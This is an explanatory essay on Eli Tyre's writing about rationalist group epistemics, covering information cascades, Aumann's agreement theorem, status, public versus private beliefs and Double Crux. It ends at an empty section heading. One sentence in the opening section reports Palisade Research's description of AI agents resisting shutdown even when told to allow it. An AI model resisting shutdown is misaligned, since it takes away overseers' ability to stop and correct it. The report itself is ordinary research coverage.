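# Eli Tyre on group epistemics and social dynamics in the rationalist community

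## Eli Tyre and the community he writes about

Eli Tyre is head of strategy at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the hacking abilities of AI models and how far people can control them. Since 2015 he has taken part in the rationalist community, the people and institutions that grew up around the web forum LessWrong. Its members try to reason more accurately, and many fear that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. Much of Tyre's writing is about the community itself, particularly its group epistemics, meaning how a group forms, shares and corrects its beliefs.

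According to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*, people usually trace rationalist writing to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases that is now the economist Robin Hanson's personal blog. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor, started LessWrong as an offshoot in 2009 and dedicated it to "applied rationality". The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) later ran workshops teaching people to apply thinking techniques to their own beliefs and plans. Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs LessWrong, instead emphasises a community whose members publish ideas and criticise one another's. Someone can reason better after a workshop and still not know how much to change their mind when a friend they respect disagrees.

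Tyre worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2021 as an instructor and curriculum developer. By his own account, he has done more than anyone else to develop Double Crux, CFAR's technique for resolving disagreements. He has also done contract work for Lightcone, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and for several smaller organisations in the same circle. He now divides his time between Palisade and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, where he facilitates grant rounds. Palisade's staff run experiments and brief politicians. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes AI agents that resisted shutdown even when instructed to allow it, and meetings with members of Congress and executive branch officials. Tyre has worked for several of the organisations whose habits of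 belief he discusses, which gives him a close view of them and a stake in how they fare.

Tyre's longer pieces are mostly on LessWrong, where he has written about subjects as varied as cryonics and the decision to go to war. Of these, "Public beliefs vs. Private beliefs" (June 2022), about which beliefs a speaker may ask others to share, bears most directly on group epistemics. He posts shorter notes in *Eli's shortform feed*, also on LessWrong, and unpolished essays on his blog, Musings and Rough Drafts.

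As the blog's name suggests, Tyre often presents his ideas as provisional. He opened a list of his beliefs about Double Crux by reserving the right to change his mind. He labelled an essay on RAND, the Cold War research institute, "a middling argument", and introduced a set of impressions about the future of AI as "not my considered positions". He published a post on mental energy with a note saying he could already see that his way of dividing up the subject was importantly wrong. Some of what he writes rests on years of teaching and some on a few hours' thought, so quoting him without his caveats can easily make a guess look like a settled view.

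### When agreement is weak evidence

If ten informed people hold the same view, you can't tell from their agreement alone whether each of them looked into the matter or nine went along with the first. Economists have a standard model of the second case, the information cascade, in which one person after another follows earlier choices instead of their own evidence.

Suppose urn A holds two red balls and one blue, and urn B holds one red and two blue. Someone picks an urn by a fair coin toss and hides which it is. One at a time, people draw a ball, put it back and announce which urn they think it is. Everyone hears the announcements, but only the person who draws a ball sees it. A red ball is twice as likely to come from A as from B, so each red that a person knows of doubles the odds on A, and each blue halves them. Anyone whose odds are even goes by their own ball.

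| Person | Draws | Odds on A from own ball | Odds on A after the earlier announcements | Announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | red | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | A |
| Second | red | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | A |
| Third | blue | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | A |
| Fourth | blue | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | A |

The third person draws a blue ball, which is evidence for B, but sensibly announces A because two reds outweigh one blue. The third would also have announced A after drawing a red ball, so the fourth learns nothing from that announcement and faces the same choice as the third, as does everyone after that. A listener who treated ten announcements of A as ten independent reds would put the odds of A at 1,024 to 1. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, because only the first two announcements carried any information.

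The whole line can be wrong even though nobody in it has made a mistake. If the urn is really B, the first two people both draw red one time in nine (a third times a third), and everyone after them announces A. When the first two disagree, their evidence cancels and the next pair starts afresh, so a long enough line nearly always ends in a cascade. Pairs agree on the right urn four times as often as they agree on the wrong one, so the final cascade is wrong one time in five. Adding people does not help. If nine people instead write down the colour of their own ball in secret, the majority colour points to the right urn about 86 per cent of the time, and that figure approaches 100 per cent as the group grows.

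The secret ballot collects each person's independent impression, the view they would hold on their own evidence and reasoning before adjusting for what others think. The third person's independent impression is B. After taking the others into account, their considered view is A, and that is the view to bet on. The group misses evidence only when it hears the considered view without the impression. Saying "I drew blue, but I'd still bet on A" would have shared that evidence without making the speaker less accurate.

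*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested whether people really behave like this. Each subject privately saw a ball drawn from a hidden urn, and the subjects then took turns publicly predicting which of two urns was being used. The experimenters paid for correct predictions, so conforming for its own sake could lose a subject money. When the early predictions matched, the rational choice was to follow them regardless of one's own ball, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where this happened.

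A pattern that looks rational can have other causes. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran an experiment to find out whether cascades come from Bayesian updating, the method of revising probabilities that gives the odds in the table. They found little support for this. A much cruder rule, "follow your own signal", explained their data far better. The cruder rule can help a group. A third person who follows it announces B on drawing a blue ball, so the fourth learns something from the announcement, and a mistaken run may break up. If most people are like Huck and Oechssler's subjects, agreement is stronger evidence than the urn arithmetic implies. It is hard to know how far either result applies to a community, because members of a forum, unlike laboratory subjects, can't work out exactly how good everybody's evidence is.

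Emrik argued in *Emrik's shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum (a neighbouring site about how to do the most good), that information cascades inflate the votes established authors receive. Emrik suggested letting authors post anonymously for a week before their names appeared, but was unsure whether this would help on balance, because reputation steers readers towards good posts even though it makes it harder for good newcomers to get a hearing.

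### Aumann's agreement theorem

Cascades are a reason to distrust agreement, but Aumann's agreement theorem, a famous result among rationalists, seems to be a reason to distrust disagreement too. LessWrong has a reference page on it, *Aumann's agreement theorem*. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The theorem holds even if the two people have seen quite different evidence.

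The proof depends on common knowledge, which is much stronger than both people knowing a thing. Each must also know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. The set of possibilities that the two commonly know to contain the truth divides into pieces, one for each thing the first person might have learned. The first person's estimate must be the same in every piece, or it would not be common knowledge, so it equals the probability of the event over the whole set. The same reasoning applies to the second person's estimate, so the two estimates are equal.

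Aumann gave an example to show that two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. There are four equally likely states, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the event happens in *a* and *d*. The first person can tell only whether the state is one of *a* and *b* or one of *c* and *d*. The second can tell only whether it is *d*. Suppose the true state is *a*. The first person's estimate is then 1/2 and the second's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate. But for all the second person knows, the state is *c*, and in *c* the first person would be unsure whether the second's estimate was 1/3 or 1. So the second person can't be sure that the first knows the second's estimate, and the two estimates can stay different. They can reach agreement by announcing their estimates. Once the second person says "1/3", both can rule out *d*. When the first person still says "1/2", the second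 can also rule out *c* and moves to 1/2.

Another of Aumann's illustrations is closer to ordinary argument. Two people start out considering every bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once, and one gets heads and the other tails, so they estimate the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. When they share these estimates, both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that each tosses the coin four times, and one gets three heads and the other gets one. Their estimates are again 2/3 and 1/3, but this time neither knows how many tosses the other made, and each may be inclined to rely more on their own estimate. By the theorem, they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised estimates. They would agree in one step if they told each other the results of their tosses.

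Real conversations seldom meet the theorem's conditions, the most contentious of which is common priors. Aumann took this assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that the theorem might count against the assumption, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily. He thought that evidence inconclusive because each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias, and because people may also disregard information they find unpleasant, as the psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him.

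Even a common prior would not guarantee agreement. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (Lederman 2015) identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, that each updates on it by the standard rule, that each updates only on truths, and that anyone who knows a thing knows that they know it. If any one of these assumptions is weakened in a natural way, the two can disagree again. Two people talking at a whiteboard usually know very little of this about each other. A dispute that outlasts an afternoon's talk is therefore weak evidence that somebody is being irrational, though it is a good reason to ask what evidence the other person has not yet shared.

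### Tyre's account of status

The people in these models want only to be right, whereas members of an actual community also want jobs, friends and interesting conversations, and depend on one another for them. In his blog essay "A mechanistic description of status", Tyre tried to derive prestige from that dependence, much as one can derive natural selection from inheritance, mutation and differences in reproductive success. He thought the essay "pretty bad" and in need of rewriting, but its argument is clear enough to examine.

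His first axiom is that people have goals, which can be anything from money to a particular lunchbox. The second is that some people control resources that affect other people's goals. Money is the obvious example because it serves nearly every goal, but Tyre also counts being fun to spend time with, or knowing a lot about late sixteenth-century Swedish architecture if somebody wants to learn about it. The third axiom is that people are more willing to help those who can help them. Tyre proposed that A's willingness to ally with B is roughly proportional to B's power over the things A wants, multiplied by the chance that B will help. Someone who is half as likely to return a favour therefore has to be twice as useful, so jerks can have allies only if they are powerful.

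Pairs of people trading favours do not by themselves give anyone general status. Tyre got from the pairs to a hierarchy with the lemma that other people's willingness to do someone favours is itself a resource. If you meet someone who has nothing you want but whom everyone in your circle respects, the others will do favours at that person's request. Some of those favours might help you, so you benefit from being liked by that person too. Your goodwill then gives the next newcomer one more reason to seek that person's liking. In Tyre's account, this process reduces the many separate relationships to something like a single score for each person, and others treat them accordingly. He added that nobody needs to calculate any of this, since people can act on their feelings about each other. He also said that what matters in a given encounter is closer to the difference between the two people's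 scores, because people with resources of their own need less help.

The step to a single score is the weakest part. The axioms make favour attract favour, but a community with two sets of goals could just as well end up with two rankings, and the essay contains no observations that would show which happens. The loop is still connected to real usefulness. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Hypothesis about how social stuff works and arises*, one participant compared status signalling to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges try to pick the face that the other judges will pick, and added that there could still be a real beauty contest underneath. The reply was an emphatic yes, with a summary of the same mechanism that begins "people help people who can help them".

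Tyre wrote about favours in general and did not apply the argument to belief, but it is simple to extend. Agreeing with somebody is among the easiest favours to do, and by his third axiom the people with the most to offer will receive the most agreement. A newcomer who agrees with a respected researcher may be following better evidence, as the third person at the urn does, or may be hoping for a job, and the two look alike to an observer.

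## Public and private beliefs

Speakers can make their agreement easier to interpret by saying what a belief is based on and whether they want others to share it. Tyre proposed a way to do this in the LessWrong post *Public beliefs vs. Private beliefs* (1 June 2022).

Tyre calls a belief public when a person bases it on evidence and reasoning laid out so that others can check them. Anyone who states a public belief implicitly claims that every right-thinking person who examined the evidence would agree. If someone disagrees, the speaker ought to defend the claim in open debate. Once people reach a consensus, others can take the claim for granted and build on it.

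A private belief rests on experience that others have not had, or on reasoning that the speaker can't lay out. The speaker truthfully reports holding it but does not claim that the listener should too. Discussing it may or may not be worthwhile, and the two should be able to "agree to disagree". A private belief need not be secret. Tyre told one commenter that he could express distaste for something without asking anyone else to feel the same way.

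Tyre's example is Circling, a practice in which a small group describe what they are noticing and feeling as they talk, including their reactions to one another. He thinks it develops introspection, sensitivity to other people and a clearer sense of the difference between the world and one's picture of it. A participant might learn to say "I imagine you're annoyed with me" instead of "you're annoyed with me". He also thinks Circling is relevant to rationality, but he did not think the write-ups explaining why ought to convince a sceptic. He still called the belief his calibrated view, so by "private" he did not mean tentative. A sceptic learns from him that Circling seemed to work for him, and would have to try it or look for other evidence to find out more.

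### Permission to believe without a defence

Tyre argues for the distinction mainly because of how it affects people's private thinking. He believes many people feel they aren't allowed to voice an opinion, or even hold one, unless they are prepared to defend it in public. This limits what they think about, because someone who can picture friends disapproving of them as a bad rationalist will avoid lines of thought that could lead to that disapproval. Tyre compared it to keeping a diary that you know others will read. If a community accepts that its members may hold beliefs they can't defend, they can admit to themselves what they think before working out whether they could win an argument about it. Tyre also finds that he can voice more ideas without conflict when he makes clear that he hasn't argued for them well enough to persuade anyone.

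Tyre suspected that this pressure "hobbles" thinking. This empirical claim is plausible, but the pressure also does some good, since people who try to write out their reasons for an opinion sometimes discover that they don't have any. Tyre said that he values rigour highly but values being honest with himself even more, and he labelled that preference a private belief. In a comment on the post, Emrik described another drawback, which is that people who won't admit to beliefs they can't justify may refuse to learn from a large class of evidence. Emrik added that, in severe cases, they tend to read academic papers in preference to blog posts.

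At CFAR, Tyre and his colleagues used the phrase "having a cloak" for keeping beliefs about one's own plans private. An ambitious plan can be fragile at first. After telling people about it, the planner often starts to wonder whether they are impressive enough to succeed, or spends effort fending off casual pessimism. A cloak can be plain secrecy, or a true but incomplete description that gives other people a way to think about the planner's work while the planner pursues something larger.

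Tyre illustrated this with a conjecture about Amazon in 1999. He guessed that Jeff Bezos already had at least a vague idea of the company's long-term future. Tyre thought that if Bezos had announced a plan to conquer most of online retail and build one of the ten most valuable companies in the world, many people would have mocked him, and the announcement would not have helped. Only Bezos and the core team needed to believe in the plan, and everyone else could think of Amazon as an online bookstore. One commenter pointed out that the expectation of huge growth in online retail had helped to justify the dot-com bubble, and thought that Amazon had always meant to expand beyond books. If so, Bezos may have had little need to hide the larger plan.

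A cloak does no harm to a neighbour who asks what you do for a living, but it can harm an investor or a new employee, who may make a major decision based on a description that omits the most important part. Tyre did not discuss such cases, but his rule about influencing other people seems to require dropping the cloak.

### Asking others to act

Tyre raised the objection that people already hold too many beliefs without any standard of evidence and hardly need encouragement. He replied that a private belief is a person's own model of the world, and that its holder should never expect or insist that others act on it. Anyone who wants to influence what other people do has to justify the claim.

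He applied this to polyamory. A person may believe on intuition alone that polyamory is bad for people's psychology, and may decline to be polyamorous for that reason. Tyre thought it "quite bad" if such a person felt pressure to do otherwise. But someone who wants the community to discourage polyamory must give reasons that others can criticise, even if their belief and its grounds are exactly the same, because they are trying to change what others do.

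The rule favors whatever a community already does. Under it, someone who correctly senses that a common practice is hurting people, but can't say how, can avoid the practice but shouldn't campaign against it, even though the practice may have spread without anybody justifying it. Tyre does let such a person announce the private belief to find others who share it and form a space where they can assume it and build on it. This gives the dissenter allies, but people who already agree are badly placed to find out that they are wrong.

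A commenter on *Public beliefs vs. Private beliefs* asked about voting, which imposes a voter's beliefs on others indirectly, even if each vote is less than a millionth of the decision. Tyre answered that any belief that motivates a vote on public policy is a public belief. He made an exception for votes that mostly add up preferences, such as whether a shared house should have quiet or loud hallways. Otherwise he considered it impolite to rely on illegible reasoning that others have had no chance to criticise, though he said it might sometimes be unavoidable. The commenter agreed that voters have a responsibility to try to believe what is true, but not that relying on illegible reasoning was impolite.

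The commenter has a good case. The secret ballot at the urn beat the cascade because each person voted on a ball that nobody else had seen. A voter who has worked in a hospital for twenty years may have an equally informative sense of whether a health policy will work, and be just as unable to show it to anyone. If voters set such evidence aside, the result will reflect less of what they know. Tyre's norm would let critics catch more bad reasoning before the vote. Whether that is worth the lost information depends on how good people's illegible judgements are on the question.

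Another objection in the thread was that false beliefs hurt people even when the believer asks nothing of anyone. The commenter recalled the example of a ship's captain who chooses to believe that a shaky ship can make its voyage, and drowns a lot of people. The belief is hard to separate from the voyage, because a captain who is sure of the ship and owes a lot of money is pretty much committed to sailing. The example comes from the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who wrote about a shipowner rather than a captain. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2022) explains that Clifford thought it was always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. In a passage that The Marginalian (2017) quotes, he argued that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his guilt depends on how he came by the belief. Clifford also thought it impossible to condemn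 an action without condemning the belief that suggests it.

Tyre replied that he did not think everyone has a right to false beliefs either. But if people's false beliefs do not impose on him, directly or indirectly, he considers them a matter between those people and their own commitment to rationality. On this view, he has no standing to dictate what they believe, even though they can be wrong. In *the right to be wrong*, srconstantin (2017) had made a similar distinction when discussing the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's claim that people have a right to disagree with those who know better. Such a right, whatever it consists of, can't make the person who disagrees more likely to be correct.

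The reply implicitly changes Tyre's original rule, which was about expecting or demanding that others act on your belief. The shipowner does neither. He puts the passengers at risk by acting on his own belief about the hull, which they need never hear. A rule against imposing on people covers him, but as the question about voting showed, it also covers much else, including employers, parents and doctors acting on hunches that affect other people. The commenter who brought up the captain conceded to Tyre that even if nobody has a right to false beliefs, people need not be ready to defend every belief at any moment, however tired or busy.

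### Vaniver's earlier distinction

Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong, curated Tyre's post, meaning that he recommended it to the site's readers as especially worth reading. He had at first thought it repeated *Public Positions and Private Guts* (2018), an essay by another LessWrong writer, Vaniver. Vaniver sometimes taught for CFAR and credited the concept to a talk by Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders.

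Vaniver started from a formal style of conversation in which each speaker adds statements to what everyone already accepts. When a step is too large, the listener objects and the speaker fills in the gap, as in a mathematical proof. Public positions are the beliefs that people can communicate in this way. Private guts are the hunches and feelings that actually produce many beliefs, and they are private in the sense that they are hard to put into words. Vaniver dislikes the smell of oranges and can easily tell you so, but no argument will make you dislike it too. A forecaster's sense of how an election will go may similarly come from a lot of mental processing that the forecaster can't inspect.

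The two pairs of terms overlap, but Vaniver was mostly interested in how people reconcile their hunches with their arguments, and in how a small team such as a startup can come to share a hunch. Tyre added rules about what people may ask of one another. Arnold valued the post for connecting the idea to ambition and to "hero licensing", the notion that a person needs some kind of permission before attempting anything great. He also thought the distinction useful for group epistemics and for coordinating strategy. He later said he had also wanted to boost posts about rationality because posts about AI were crowding out everything else on LessWrong that month, though he thought this one good enough to curate anyway.

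Vaniver's essay also provides some support for Tyre's claim about permission. One reader reported often being reluctant to set out positions that came from private guts. The reader said that having a name for such positions made it feel more legitimate to try, and encouraged further work on a long series of posts that began as strong intuitions without a legible argument. This is only one person's report, but it describes the effect Tyre predicted.

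The essay also makes Tyre's rule about influencing others look more demanding. Vaniver thought it nearly impossible to reason correctly about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival, without relying on private gut judgements. Some sound reasoning may be impossible to lay out. *limits to legibility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why using the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Part of the program searches through possible moves, and anyone can follow the resulting sequence of board positions as an argument. The rest is a neural network, whose evaluation of a position does not break down into such steps. If judgements about existential risk are mostly like the network's evaluations, people who follow Tyre's rule will find it hardest to ask for action on the subject that many in his community care about most.

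### Objections to the words

Duncan Sabien, who had also taught at CFAR, thought Tyre's distinction was real and useful but expected the words "public" and "private" to cause confusion. People sometimes keep quiet about a belief because they haven't yet put their reasons into clear terms, but they may also do so when their reasons are clear and their society can't tolerate hearing them. Sabien's example was someone in a bigoted society who believes that you shouldn't treat every member of a group as if they were its median member. He thought that if "private" became the standard word for a belief whose grounds haven't been made clear, people would assume that anyone who stays silent has no good argument.

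Tyre restated this objection to Sabien's satisfaction and accepted it. He suggested "personal" as a replacement, but said he would prefer people to skip the label and say that they believe something and haven't yet argued for it well enough for others to accept it.

Sabien objected again when Arnold curated the post, because he thought curation would help the terms stick. He offered to make small bets on this and noted that commenters were already getting confused. Arnold replied that he had not considered the jargon at all when curating the post. The comments had persuaded him that it was "more of an intermediate stage of grappling with the concepts" than their final form. He still stood by his decision, since a post does not have to be perfect to deserve curation.

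Emrik pointed out a different clash, and remembered seeing people call independent impressions and considered views "public" and "private" beliefs. If those names apply in that order, the third person at the urn, who drew blue but would bet on A, has a public belief in B and a private belief in A. Tyre would call the belief in B private, because nobody else saw the ball. A listener who mixed up the two vocabularies could therefore count the same evidence twice or miss it. Emrik preferred to call beliefs "legible" or "illegible", to show how productive a conversation about them was likely to be.

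When Tyre later asked Arnold and Sabien to help find better terms, he considered "illegible belief" but rejected it, because he might have a legible argument that would take a lot of careful explanation and background, and not want to claim for the moment that others should accept its conclusion. This led him to restate the idea as a stance that a person can take towards a belief, more than a kind of belief. Someone believes a thing, and separately either does or does not claim that others should agree on the basis of public information. He suggested the names "argument stance" and "impression stance", and immediately called his suggestions bad.

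The names may be bad, but the restatement is better than the original definitions, which tied a belief's grounds to what the speaker asks of listeners. Either can vary without the other. A mathematician can have a proof without asking others to accept the theorem, and a preacher may demand assent on grounds that nobody can check. Sabien's silent dissenter has clear reasons but makes no public claim. The restatement also explains Tyre's remark about voting, since a person who votes on a hunch takes a stance that affects everyone, even though the vote doesn't make the hunch legible.

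### What a listener can learn from a private belief

One commenter on *Public beliefs vs. Private beliefs* felt that, given Aumann's theorem, there was something off about a belief that others aren't expected to share. A rational person's belief is itself strong evidence, and ideal reasoners would not agree to disagree. The commenter conceded that people very rarely treat each other's beliefs this way when they can't quickly check who was right, so real communities may need norms like Tyre's. Tyre did not reply in the thread.

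Tyre's definition contains an answer, because someone who states a private belief is giving the listener "the true information that I believe it", and the listener is free to learn from that. His norms restrict what the speaker may demand but leave open how much the listener should change their mind. Agreeing to disagree can then mean ending the conversation without resentment, even if both people have changed their estimates.

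How much a listener should change their mind depends on how reliable the speaker is, and the listener can sometimes judge that without understanding the speaker's reasons. Another commenter gave the example of doctors and nurses who, after seeing many patients, learn to have "doomy feelings" about certain combinations of symptoms. The commenter suggested that people might turn some private beliefs into something close to public ones by showing that they are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a hospital's records show that one in three of the patients a nurse worried about got worse within a day, compared with one in fifty of the rest. A doctor who has never had the feeling can check those figures and has good reason to act on the nurse's next warning.

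This works only where there are outcomes to record. A nurse may get hundreds of results in a year. Someone with a strong hunch about whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe has no comparable record, and a good record on other questions may not carry over to this one.

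## Double Crux and the conduct of disagreements

When a hunch has no track record, a listener can still try to find out what it is based on. Double Crux, the technique Tyre worked on at CFAR, gives two people who disagree a way to do this for each other. A crux is a claim that would change your mind about the question in dispute if you changed your mind about the claim. A double crux is a crux both people share. Tyre capitalizes the term only when referring to the technique.

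Duncan Sabien wrote a long public explanation of Double Crux, which CFAR published in 2016. Two people who disagree about a claim, A, look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about and that could change either person's mind about A. The one who believes A would give it up if they learned B was false, and the one who rejects A would accept it if they learned B was true. In most arguments, people hide what their views depend on so that an opponent won't know where to attack, and each has to guess at the other's reasons. Sabien thought that two people who want the truth could save that effort by telling each other, because each knows their own beliefs best.

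### School uniforms in five steps

In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Sabien gives five steps and uses the example of a dispute about school uniforms that depends on whether they prevent bullying.

1. Find a disagreement. One person thinks that middle school students should wear uniforms and the other thinks they shouldn't. A difference in confidence, such as 60 per cent against 90 per cent, would also do.
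2. Operationalise it, which means restating it as something specific enough to check. The two might ask whether one particular school should require uniforms next year, and agree to count as bullying whatever pupils report in an anonymous survey.
3. Seek double cruxes. They can list their own cruxes separately and compare, or work together, each saying what it would take to change their mind. Suppose both would switch sides if they turned out to be wrong about bullying.
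4. Resonate. Each imagines the question settled either way and notices any hesitation. In Sabien's illustration, someone bets that uniforms would halve bullying, pauses, and withdraws the figure because it doesn't seem true when said aloud.
5. Repeat. The supporter may think uniforms work by making it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another's clothes, while the opponent expects bullies to find something else to mock. The two keep going until they reach something they can look up or test.

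Sabien counted it as a win when both people agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and shouldn't if they don't. The two still disagree about uniforms, but they now agree about what evidence would settle the matter. However, calling something a crux means predicting how you would react to information you don't have yet, and people get such predictions wrong. Sabien acknowledged that a pair might check their double crux conclusively and find that one of them hadn't changed their mind.

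### Tyre's revisions

In *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics*, Tyre called the five steps an early attempt to describe moves that help, and said that finding double cruxes is much more complicated in practice. He does not endorse the steps as a way to run a conversation. He thinks it is useful for people to list their own cruxes, but double cruxes more often appear when one person makes a point and the other checks whether it is a crux for them. If the opponent of uniforms says that poor families can't afford them, the supporter can ask, "Would I drop the idea if that were true?" This is probably easier than coming up with a crux unprompted.

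Tyre attributed about 60 per cent of the method's power to operationalising, or being specific. He estimated that about half of disagreements disappear when people do this, though he added that it happens less often than people think. Sabien's chapter gives an example from Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. In the 1950s, Sherman Kent of the CIA found that analysts who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent by it. Those analysts disagreed without knowing it, but attaching numbers to words can also show two people that they never disagreed. Tyre's percentages are estimates from practice, not based on counts, so they are best read as a ranking of what matters most.

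A specific case can serve as a crux. Two people arguing about whether advertising does more good than harm might agree to discuss beer commercials. If they think beer commercials capture the original question, changing their minds about the commercials would change their minds about advertising. Tyre distinguished this evidential kind of crux from the more common causal kind, such as the effect of uniforms on bullying.

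Tyre also advises people to write down the chain of cruxes and keep it in view, and to paraphrase each other often, because people constantly talk past each other without noticing. He strongly favours having a facilitator for nearly any tricky conversation, since the two people arguing are absorbed in the subject and a third can keep track of where the conversation is going. About 60 per cent of what he does as a facilitator comes from Double Crux. The rest includes Nonviolent Communication, a method of talking about feelings and needs without blame, and ways of helping someone express a half-formed idea.

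Tyre thinks the method works best for two people who have strong gut intuitions, even ones they don't trust, and must make a real decision together. He imagined Alice and Bob, who lean in opposite directions on open borders and agree that neither knows enough economics to decide. Tyre called this a great starting point, but a commenter on Sabien's chapter described how such a conversation can go wrong. Several rationalists who knew no medicine had tried to work out whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly by searching their own beliefs for a testable crux, when they should have opened a textbook. Alice and Bob can avoid this by using the conversation to decide what to read.

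Gut intuitions also pose a problem when the people who have them can't explain them. Tyre thinks there is almost always a way to draw out the underlying belief. The simplest, which he did not claim always works, is to test the intuition on many examples. If a nurse has a bad feeling about a patient, a doctor could ask whether the feeling would remain if the patient were twenty years younger, or had no fever. After enough variations, the two may be able to say what triggers the feeling, even though the nurse never could alone.

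Tyre doubted that most participants in CFAR's 55-to-70-minute class learned to find double cruxes. He thought he could teach one person the basics in about three hours, but was highly sceptical that most of the important skills could be taught except in person and roughly one to one. He saw the class as valuable mainly for spreading the word "crux".

### Beliefs with many supports

People sometimes object that their belief rests on many considerations, none of which would change their mind by itself. Tyre replied that he finds double cruxes even when people expect their beliefs to have this structure. He also argued that if Alice's and Bob's views each depended on 50 independent factors, it would be very unlikely for most of them to point one way for Alice and the other way for Bob. He concluded that something must connect the factors, and that the crux is whatever belief makes Alice and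 Bob read so many of them differently.

The argument is sound when a large majority of the factors favour one side for one person and the other side for the other. Suppose each of 50 considerations is equally likely to strike a person as a reason for or against a policy, and Alice and Bob judge every one independently. The chance that one of them finds at least 35 in favour while the other finds at least 35 against is about one in 46,000. A common cause, such as a disagreement about whether governments usually achieve what they intend, is a much better explanation than chance.

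But two people can disagree strongly without such a lopsided count. The chance that one finds at least 27 considerations in favour and the other at least 27 against is better than one in five. If each consideration multiplies the odds by 1.5, a split of 27 to 23 takes Alice from even odds to about 5 to 1 in favour (1.5 to the fourth power), and the reverse split takes Bob to about 5 to 1 against. Each is then more than 80 per cent sure, but neither has a crux, because the 50 considerations are unconnected and reversing any one of them would still leave Alice at better than 2 to 1. Such splits are rarer in life than in this model, because people who see the same evidence tend to read much of it the same way. Even so, Tyre's reply is more convincing about people whose reasons all point one way than about confident people in general.

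It can also fail when the common cause is not something the two could investigate. Someone who badly wants a conclusion to be true will interpret all 50 considerations in its favour. If Alice and Bob disagree because of such a desire, they might discover this and still have no factual claim to check.

Tyre considers conjunctive cruxes common. These fall between a single crux and 50 small considerations, and a person who has one would change their mind about X only after changing it about both Y and Z. For example, someone who likes school uniforms because they reduce bullying and save parents money might need to give up both reasons before changing their mind. A commenter who had been through CFAR's training said it completely ignored this possibility, which had always been their biggest objection to the technique. Sabien does touch on it in the 2016 essay, advising people who have, say,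 eight reasons, any five of which are sufficient, to say so and carry on as best they can.

In such cases, Tyre sometimes has people instead list all the key considerations, check that the list is complete and relevant, and take them one at a time, breaking each into smaller ones where necessary. He thinks this requires paper and a firm but gentle facilitator, because nearly everyone tries to jump between considerations and can concentrate on one only if they feel sure the others won't be forgotten.

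### Values, blind spots and evidence

Double Crux seems harder to apply to disputes about values, but Tyre thinks disagreements rarely come down to fundamental values. He also thinks values are often like beliefs, in that some evidence could in principle persuade a person to drop them. For example, an opponent of school uniforms might hold that children should choose their own clothes even if it means more bullying, but might reconsider if most pupils at schools with uniforms said they felt freer for not having to think about clothes. Tyre accepts that some values may be beyond the method, but he suspects that people who think they have reached a fundamental difference could have done better by taking the conversation another way. This is useful advice to a facilitator, but the claim is hard to refute because one can make it about any conversation that fails.

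Tyre had no method for psychological blind spots, and often could no longer make a conversation go well once it ran into one. He also thinks incentives strongly influence what people believe, which makes him less optimistic about conversational tools in general. He considers three-way Double Crux unworkable, and would instead have two people use the method first and then have one of them use it with the third. He thinks a group of more than about six people needs some other method.

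The evidence that Double Crux works comes mostly from people who have taught or used it. Sabien reported "some preliminary success" and wrote that the method "has yet to receive formal study". He cited psychological research on defensiveness, which makes it plausible that people think better when they aren't protecting their self-image but doesn't test the method. The commenter who complained about conjunctive cruxes said the method often worked anyway, and had the impression that the general frame mattered more than the precise procedure. A test would have to compare Double Crux with an equally long, well-facilitated conversation that did not use cruxes, and measure accuracy as well as agreement, since a pair can settle on a false double crux.

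### Catching someone out

Tyre worried that readers of LessWrong would use specific questions to trap people in inconsistencies. In his experience, people rarely change their minds when they feel trapped, but often do when they feel understood and then hear relevant evidence. He thought it was generally more productive to help the other person express and support their point, even if you suspect it is wrong.

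Zack M. Davis, a LessWrong writer, replied in the comments on Tyre's notes that exposing a real inconsistency is itself collaborative, because it helps the person see a flaw in their thinking. People in general may resent this, he said, but people who use Double Crux are presumably trying to be rational. If his own ideas contained an inconsistency, he would want to hear about it right away. He thought it wasted everyone's time to pretend to substantiate something that can't be substantiated. He also asked Tyre to specify the exceptions to "in general (but not universally)."

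Davis and Tyre agree more than their exchange suggests. Davis said people should obviously try to understand each other first, because the faults you find in something you don't understand are probably your own misunderstandings. Tyre was talking about points you only suspect are wrong. If you can paraphrase a view to its holder's satisfaction and still see a contradiction, Tyre's observation about feeling trapped is a reason to be tactful, but hardly a reason to keep quiet. Another commenter suggested checking how central an inconsistency is before dwelling on it, which is much like asking whether it affects a crux.

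### Two public disputes

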